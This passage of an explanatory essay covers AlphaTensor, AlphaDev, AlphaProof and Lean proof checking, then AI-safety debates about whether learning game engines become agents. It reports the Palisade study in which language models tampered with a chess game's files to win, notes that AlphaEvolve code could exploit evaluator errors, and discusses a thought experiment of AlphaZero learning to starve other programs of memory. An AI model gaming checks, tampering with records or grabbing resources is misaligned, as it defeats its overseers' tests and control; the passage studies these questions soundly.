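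Fixed-length sorting routines can be checked just as completely. A program that only compares and moves numbers treats 2, 7, 5 exactly as it treats 20, 70, 50, so testing every possible order is enough. For five numbers there are 541 orders, counting ties. Mankowitz and colleagues also had AlphaDev write a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format, and it was about three times as fast as the human version. They tested its correctness during training on 80 typical inputs, which is weaker evidence than a proof because a program could pass all 80 tests and still fail on an unusual input.

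A complete proof of correctness does not show whether the reward measured what people wanted. AlphaTensor's usual reward counts multiplications, but users care about running time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the program also lost points for the time measured on a particular chip. It found a method that ran faster than applying Strassen's twice, with the same number of multiplications and more additions. The additions happened to suit the way the software grouped operations for that chip. Methods tuned for a graphics chip did not do well on Google's own chips, and vice versa.

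Neither reward accounted for rounding errors, which build up differently in different methods and can matter a great deal in scientific work. A mathematically correct method that runs fast on the right chip can still be too inaccurate for some uses.

The problem remains in AlphaEvolve, where the user writes the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often recognized what they had left out only after seeing early results.

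With AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, at least, people have time to notice such mistakes. People choose the game and the reward, and the programs produce fixed algorithms that others can study, translate or reject. The fifth reason for calling an engine a tool was that others act on its output, and this fits these two programs better than it fits a chess engine in a tournament. The fourth reason also applies, because AlphaTensor's search contains only tensors, and AlphaDev's contains only short sorting or decoding programs and their effects on registers and memory.

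AlphaEvolve weakens the fourth reason. A move in AlphaTensor's game is three lists of numbers, whereas a move in AlphaEvolve is code that the evaluator runs. The user marks which parts of the program may change, but a changed part could in principle do anything the computer permits, including exploiting an error in the evaluator to get a higher score. The limits therefore depend on how carefully people write the evaluator and isolate the computer that runs it.

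## AlphaProof: proof search that keeps learning while in use

A computer can check AlphaTensor's answers by adding up the moves, but mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, which other mathematicians have to read to find the gaps. This doesn't always work for long proofs. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, in hundreds of pages backed by large computer calculations. After years of review, the referees still couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

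A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to the proof assistant Lean. On a hard problem, it keeps training as it works, so its network has changed by the time it completes the proof.

### A proof as a path in a tree

Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. As someone writes a proof, Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. An instruction that changes the proof state is called a tactic.

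Take three whole numbers a, b and c, and the claim that if a = b, then a + c = b + c. Here are some tactics a user might try:

| Proof state | Tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `rw [h]` (rewrite the goal using fact h) | Error: there is no fact h yet |
| Start | `intro h` (assume the "if" part and name it h) | New state: h is the fact a = b, and the goal is a + c = b + c |
| After `intro h` | `exact h` (h is already the goal) | Error: h is a different statement |
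| After `intro h` | `induction c` (argue step by step from c = 0) | Two new goals: the case c = 0, and the step from any c to c + 1 |
| After `intro h` | `rw [h]` | The goal becomes b + c = b + c, which Lean proves automatically |

The proof is `intro h` followed by `rw [h]`, a path of two moves through a tree of proof states. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks the complete proof against the basic rules of logic.

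AlphaProof searches this tree much as AlphaZero searches a tree of chess positions, with Lean supplying the exact rules. Unlike a chess move, a tactic such as `induction c` creates several goals, all of which must be proved. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on an account by Julian Schrittwieser, the search gives such a state the value of its hardest goal. Similarly, when it is the opponent's turn, minimax gives the position the value of the opponent's best reply.

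Tactics are also pieces of text, with no fixed list to choose from, so AlphaProof's network is a language model that proposes them. It is fairly small, with 3 billion parameters in the slightly updated version that *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tested. Earlier provers had used tree search in Lean, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) credits AlphaProof with adding a value network in AlphaZero's style.

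### Training on translated problems

AlphaZero could generate its own chess positions through self-play, but a prover needs statements to prove. DeepMind first trained the network on the proofs in Mathlib. It then adapted Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from English into Lean, Thomas Hubert of DeepMind said at a briefing covered in Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), or roughly 80 for each problem.

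Many translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered for training, as Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* points out. For example, if Gemini translates "n − 1 is always less than n" with n as a natural number, the statement becomes false, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can still learn from disproving a mistranslated one.

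### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested the system on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of them, two in algebra and one in number theory. A separate program for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

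One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. But contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days on a single problem. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand, which reportedly took more than a day for a combinatorics problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters.

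Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all pairs of numbers for which…". According to a passage of the *Nature* paper, quoted by a reader in the thread opened by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, including the right one for every applicable problem. AlphaProof then had to prove the right candidate and could discard the others by disproving them.

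### Training for a single problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof starts a new round of reinforcement learning devoted to the problem in front of it:

1. A language model writes many variants of the problem.
2. AlphaProof searches for proofs and disproofs of the variants and of the original.
3. Lean checks the results, and the network trains on the ones that pass.
4. The updated network searches again, and the loop continues until it finds a proof of the original.

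This is reinforcement learning at test time, meaning while the system is in use. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the variants as a curriculum tailored to one problem, which replaces the 80 million general statements as training data. Domrigby's notes put the number of variants in the thousands, while Dong-A Ilbo puts it in the millions. On the discussion site for Lean users, Rute (2024) passed on examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the system might try the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

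The number theory problem from the 2024 contest shows how this could help. The task is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only answer is a = b = 1, and the key to the proof is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, a number that doesn't appear in the problem statement.

In a made-up variant, b is always 1, so the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. With a = 2, their greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1. In general it is a + 1 when n is odd and at most 2 when n is even, so it can become constant only if a = 1. This is much easier to prove, and the proof depends on a + 1, which is what ab + 1 becomes when b is 1. A network that trains on this proof and similar ones may become more likely to try ab + 1 in the full problem.

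Easier variants also give the system successes to learn from. Lean gives no credit for an almost finished proof, so a system that practiced only on the original problem would fail every time and never earn a reward.

Searching for longer with the same network is often a poor substitute for further training. Suppose a proof needs three unusual tactics, and the network proposes each of them once in 10,000 tries. A single attempt then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing all three. If training raises the frequency of each tactic to one in 50, the chance becomes one in 125,000. Tree search narrows the gap because it can return to a promising state and continue from there, but it needs good value estimates to recognize such states. KataGo's search had the same difficulty with rings of stones. Training can also change the value estimates.

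Hubert has suggested that this step was crucial at the Olympiad, according to Lemmata. It doesn't always work, though, as the two unsolved problems show. The proofs it leads to may not be enlightening either. Lemmata found that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem by working at length through separate cases, without proving a general result about the functions in question.

### A tool that changes in use

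The sixth reason for calling an engine a tool was that the program does not change in use. AlphaProof does change. It works like a chess program that stops at a difficult position, plays thousands of training games from similar positions, and only then moves. It also creates its own training material, so it fits Gwern's description of a system that chooses its data more closely than AlphaZero fits it.

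According to Lemmata, however, the parameters adapt to one problem only, so nothing carries over to the next. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of self-improvement that stops and yields a new tool, with a verified proof as the stopping point. The extra training is also optional, and in *Formal Conjectures* AlphaProof used tree search alone, with its parameters fixed.

Keeping the changes would be a small step. In the thread about the paper, Justin Asher wondered when there would be enough computing power to train large language models this way, which he saw as a step toward continuous learning. Other systems already train during use. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model that shortens Lean proofs and can keep training on the proofs it has to shorten. It receives the same long proof each time, so all the improvement is in its parameters, where people can't easily read what it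 has learned.

This kind of learning changes AlphaProof's network, so earlier tests are less informative about the version that finds a proof. This is a serious problem for a robot that keeps learning, since its new behavior goes straight to its motors. But AlphaProof's output must first pass the kernel, which doesn't learn and applies the same rules to every proof.

### What the checker guarantees

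If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. This makes a formal proof a much safer output than the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example, because a simple program can verify the proof even if no person understands it.

Users have to rule out a few loopholes. Lean lets them write `sorry` in place of a missing step or add axioms, which it accepts without proof. *Formal Conjectures* therefore counts a proof as correct only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms. The kernel can also have bugs, and the same paper mentions an exploit that its developers have since fixed. A bug is more dangerous when the prover learns from the kernel's results, because training would reinforce any false proof the kernel accepted. Checking the proof with several kernels written in different programming languages helps protect against this, because they are unlikely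 to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The mistranslated claim about n − 1 is harmless in training, but if a mathematician had asked the question, a correct disproof of the mistranslated claim would give her the wrong answer. In González (2025), *MENTA v6*, a programmer announced that he had formalized an equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, and that Lean had verified the work without any `sorry`. Another user soon pointed to a comment in the code that labeled the zeta function a stub, or placeholder. Lean can verify theorems about a placeholder, but they need not have any bearing on the real function.

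People therefore have to check the statement and make sure that the prover can't alter it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs that keeps the target statements in a separate file. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers. One set of results took more than 14,000 lines of Lean, but readers can start with the much shorter file of statements to see what it establishes.

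### Proofs by general language models

For the 2025 Olympiad, DeepMind instead used Gemini Deep Think, a general model working in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slower because it has to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, whereas Deep Think can just cite it. He expects the gap to shrink as the library grows.

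Formal provers have improved quickly as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. According to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, AxiomProver solved only eight of them during the competition itself. Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, still uses tree search, combining MCTS with a language model trained for proofs.

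*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini writes the Lean code and can call on AlphaProof to fill in missing parts. It solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a much simpler version without AlphaProof could also prove all nine, though it cost more on the hardest problems. In that version, Gemini wrote proofs, received Lean's error messages and tried again.

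The researchers ran this comparison afterward, on problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 the simple version would have solved by itself. Still, it suggests that a strong general model can do without much of AlphaProof's machinery and without training at test time. Lean's error messages change the text that Gemini works from but not Gemini's parameters, so the sixth reason holds for the simple version in a way that it doesn't for AlphaProof.

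Formal checking has become more important as AI-written proofs have grown longer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

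Checking that the formal statement meant what it was supposed to mean was easier here than in González's project, because Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement Alpöge proved matches this definition exactly and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People could therefore read what the proof establishes even though they couldn't read the proof. Understanding it will take longer, and Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. On November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

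## Whether learning turns a game engine into an agent

AlphaZero learns to judge positions, MuZero also learns what follows a move, and AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on a problem. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether such learning could make a program an agent, partly because they use the word "agent" differently. Several have used AlphaZero or a similar program as a test case.

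### A desire that never leaves the board

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argued that AlphaZero cannot become a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different kinds of situation. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which acting requires both beliefs and desires. Improving a machine's beliefs does not give it new desires. A machine has a desire in this sense if talking about desires helps to predict what it will do, whether or not it feels anything, so even a thermostat has a very narrow desire.

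They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behavior in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that finds salad acquires the desire to eat it. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This can produce the narrower desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the broader desire to win chess matches. A program with that broader desire, and enough knowledge of the world, would try to persuade people to play against it.

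Looking out of the window can correct your belief about rain, but it won't make you want rain unless you already want something that rain would help with. Jebari and Lundborg infer that new desires come from old ones and are never more productive than the old ones were. A narrow program therefore can't turn itself into a general agent just by becoming more intelligent, a scenario they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would need an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

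They admit that people might build a general agent by mistake. Their example is a machine that has the broad goal of producing pig iron and looks harmless only because it isn't yet intelligent enough to do much. They consider such a mistake unlikely but don't argue the point in detail.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that the argument covers only one of two ways to acquire a desire. A system can work out that a new aim would serve an old one, or training can change the system itself. A network trained to play the video game StarCraft starts with random parameters and no desire to win, so it could never acquire a first desire if desires came only from earlier ones.

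Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which they allow for. But some researchers treat the network and the algorithm that updates it as two parts of a single agent, in which case the change comes from inside the agent. Ngo pointed out that whether a general agent emerges by itself or people create it by accident may depend only on where you draw the agent's boundary.

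The boundary hardly matters for AlphaZero. Its search cannot change its parameters after training. Training does change them, but every example is a position from a board game, so nothing favors a preference about anything else. Jebari and Lundborg are probably right about AlphaZero, but because of what it trains on, not because of the nature of desires. One reader of Ngo's reply brought up language models, which learn to predict text written by people and might pick up people's ways of pursuing goals. The argument about desires gives no reason to think this couldn't happen.

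### Six traits

Ngo also objected that this use of "desire" is too broad, since a rock could then count as brilliant at fulfilling its desire to behave like a rock. He instead broke goal-directedness down into six traits, each a matter of degree. He thought that a calculator probably has none of them, and that a route planner has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic.

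| Trait | Meaning | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None | None in its games |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | Strong within a game | Strong in Go, weaker where its model is inaccurate |
| Consequentialism | Choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Strong | Strong, but the outcomes are predictions |
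| Scale | Sensitivity to distant and long-term effects | One board, until the game ends | One game |
| Coherence | Acting as a whole on the plan it judges best | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | Adapts to any legal reply | Adapts to replies that its model handles well |

Even ReBeL, whose search includes the player's own policy, would score low on self-awareness, because its search does not represent ReBeL as a program running on a computer.

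AlphaZero and MuZero plan only within a single game, while a person can plan across several. A chess professional might avoid her best opening in a minor tournament, and even lose a game, to keep that opening secret for a championship. AlphaZero could never do this, because its search tree contains nothing after the end of the game and its training rewards only the result. MuZero can trade an immediate reward for a later one in an Atari game, but its training doesn't reward doing worse in one game to score more in the next.

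Whether these programs are coherent is less clear. Some layers of Leela's network can identify the right move and later layers override it, which looks a bit like an internal conflict. The programmed search usually resolves it, and the program then plays a single move. AlphaZero is flexible within a game, because it runs a new search after every reply and readily drops a plan that has stopped working. However, the same trap will work against it in the next game, since its parameters don't change between games.

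Deep Blue would get almost the same scores as AlphaZero. It also considered long sequences of moves and chose among them by their outcomes, so neither trait depends on learning. Both programs lack self-awareness and scale, the two traits that would connect a plan to the world outside the game.

Ngo thought these traits would have to develop in training rather than appear automatically as systems become more intelligent. He expected complex, open-ended environments with many competitors to favor them most. Self-play provides plenty of competition, but chess is a very closed environment.

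### Could AlphaZero learn to shut down other programs?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, and a chess-playing AI was one of his examples. In an online discussion of goal-directed AI, one participant objected that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another replied with a way in which AlphaZero might learn to do so:

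1. The search tree takes up memory, and the programmers have forgotten to limit it or have set the limit wrongly.
2. The computer runs out of memory. To free some, the operating system shuts down a program, which may not be the one that used too much.
3. With more memory available, the search can examine more positions, so the program plays better and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to this, such as searching very widely early in the game.

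The program would have no representation of the other programs. A partial precedent is an evolutionary program for tic-tac-toe, which came to win by making the board so large that its opponents crashed.

The participant who proposed this mechanism conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, because it only supplies estimates and doesn't directly control how the tree grows. Spare memory also would not have enlarged the search during training, which used 800 simulations per move, each adding at most one position to the tree. And because the program played both sides, a larger search would have helped its opponent just as much.

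The mechanism would work only if training rewarded a program that can search more when it has more memory, against an opponent that doesn't get the same advantage. The computer would also have to run out of memory often enough for the network to learn from it. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion gave an example of a chess or Go program that had done it. Another participant concluded that a programmer could prevent the problem by capping the program's memory, without needing a theory of goals.

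In a separate discussion, a forum user named Rischel took the opposite view, arguing that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero turn the world into computers to find better Go moves. He said its network learns to match the results of a tree search, so training pulls it toward perfect Go play and not toward whatever would improve its play in the future. People and computers don't appear in the search. Someone replied that this holds only while the program has no model of the outside world or of itself, and that finding the best move would no longer be safe if the search accounted for a man in the next room who wanted to turn the program off.

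These two positions are compatible because Rischel describes where training leads if the software works as intended, while the memory example depends on a fault in the software around the search. The attacks on KataGo show that real training can fall well short of perfect play, but KataGo's mistakes were bad Go moves and affected nothing else.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, distinguishes two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and returns the best one it found, so trying a bad option only wastes time. A control process gets a single attempt, and every step affects the result. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best.

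A chess program combines selection and control. In a real game it is a control process, because it can't take moves back. It chooses each move by running a selection process on the positions in its search tree. Demski considers a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like, although he thinks some things become agent-like without any search. A plant, for example, achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment.

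By this standard Deep Blue was already agent-like when it played Kasparov, and learning added nothing essential. Learning does affect how well selection supports control, though. An engine selects moves by searching a model but uses them to control the actual game, so it can be excellent at finding moves that its model rates highly and still lose. The mismatch between model and game can be larger for MuZero than for Deep Blue, because MuZero's search doesn't use the exact rules.

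The distinction between selection and control also helps to restate Karnofsky's idea of a tool. When a player uses an engine to analyze a game, the engine only selects moves, and the player keeps control. If someone connects the same engine to a chess server, it both selects and controls. AlphaTensor is close to pure selection, since a failed attempt at a matrix multiplication method harms nobody. A walking robot is further from it because it can't undo its steps.

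### A test that gives several answers

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the squares are icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, it should start going left. They can then repeat the experiment but make the mouse's choice no longer affect where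 it ends up. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the cheese, it will no longer change its choice when they move the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment produces a different policy, but generally not the trained policy, because it is frozen.

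Search complicates this when the test is applied to chess programs. In chess, a player who has no legal move but isn't in check is stalemated, and the game is a draw. Suppose the rules changed so that stalemating the opponent counted as a win:

| System | Response to the new rule | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's training process | Produces a network that favors positions where stalemate is likely | Yes |
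| AlphaZero's trained network alone | Gives the same probabilities and values as before | No |
| Trained AlphaZero with the new rule in its search code | Plays for stalemates that its search reaches, but misjudges positions that lead to later ones | Partly |
| Deep Blue with the new rule in its search code | Does the same | Partly |
| Trained MuZero | Still predicts a draw, since its search has no written rule to change | No |

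By this test, MuZero after training is less of an agent than Deep Blue, even though it learned far more. The definition doesn't settle whether changing the search code creates a new program, in which case Deep Blue fails too, or is equivalent to letting the mouse find out that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer can depend on how one models a system. AlphaProof is even harder to classify, because its training process can run again for each hard problem.

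The test is more useful for finding out what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content to get clicks. It might push users toward extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's real opinions. But if that model learned from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model's predictions and therefore the program's policy. By this test, the program is still influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

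The same reasoning applies to the imagined program that coaches chess players. If training it with players who react differently to criticism would change its advice, it is adapting to their reactions, whether or not anyone can find a model of the player in its hidden states. AlphaZero does not adapt to people's reactions, because its training involves no people.

### World models with and without goals

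MuZero plans with a learned model. Researchers increasingly call such models world models, but the term is vague. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used it for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a world model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gave this last idea a precise form. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each of which can be a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. Let P be the real probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. The paper proves that someone could work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error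 of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which one it pursues. As a simplified example, suppose you want to know how often a worn light switch works. You ask the agent to get the light on either at most 30 times in 50 tries or more than 30 times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the one that is more likely to succeed. You can repeat this with different numbers in place of 30, and the number at which the agent's choice changes tells you roughly how often the switch works.

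If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the error is at most about 0.14. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent is about 0.02, which is larger than P, so the agent's choices might not reveal that the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices need not reveal anything useful about these probabilities, however good the agent is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment.

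The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which has one goal and no input for another, such as getting a knight to f5 by move 20. It has an exact model of chess only because programmers wrote one. MuZero also has a single goal in each game, so the theorem doesn't require its model to be accurate. This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' results on value equivalence.

Even if every general agent contains a world model, a good enough world model may not be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system that depends on this distinction. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. The system would have no goals in the world and would not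 choose actions to achieve any outcome.

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the step from a policy to a world model. A policy for many goals may contain all the information in a world model, but deriving a policy from the model also requires a goal. The code for the rules of chess, for example, perfectly models the result of each move but doesn't rank the moves. Deep Blue contained such a model and also needed a search and an objective to play chess.

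The theorem doesn't show that Bengio's proposal would work, either. Someone could still turn the finished system into an agent by attaching a "master" program like the one Tallinn described. It is also an open question whether training could produce such a capable predictor without giving it goals of its own.

### Language models that tampered with a chess game

Chess programs try to win only by choosing moves, but language models playing chess have sometimes tried other ways. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The models played by entering commands on a computer that also held the game's files. Some tampered with the game, for example by changing the recorded position to one in which they were winning.

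OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in about 37% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning about 6% of its games that way. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. All four models are old by now, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models also arguably did what the researchers literally asked, since the instruction was to win.

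Learning alone can't explain why the language models differed from AlphaZero, because AlphaZero also learned almost all of its chess knowledge. But AlphaZero learned only about chess, while the language models had also learned about files, commands and computer programs from their training text.

Planning doesn't explain the tampering either, because AlphaZero plans much further ahead in chess than any of these models. The language models trained to reason did tamper more readily than the others, so working through alternatives probably helps a model find this option. But the models also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

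The biggest difference is that the language models could change files, whereas AlphaZero can only choose chess moves. A language model restricted to chess moves might still think of editing the position, but it couldn't do so.

Suppose that MuZero had an extra action that replaced the saved position with a winning one, and that its reward depended on the recorded result. After MuZero had tried this action a few times by chance, its model would predict that the action led to a win, and its search would start to choose it. MuZero could learn this without language or any concept of cheating. A classical engine with the same action might never use it unless a programmer had written the action's effect into the rules.
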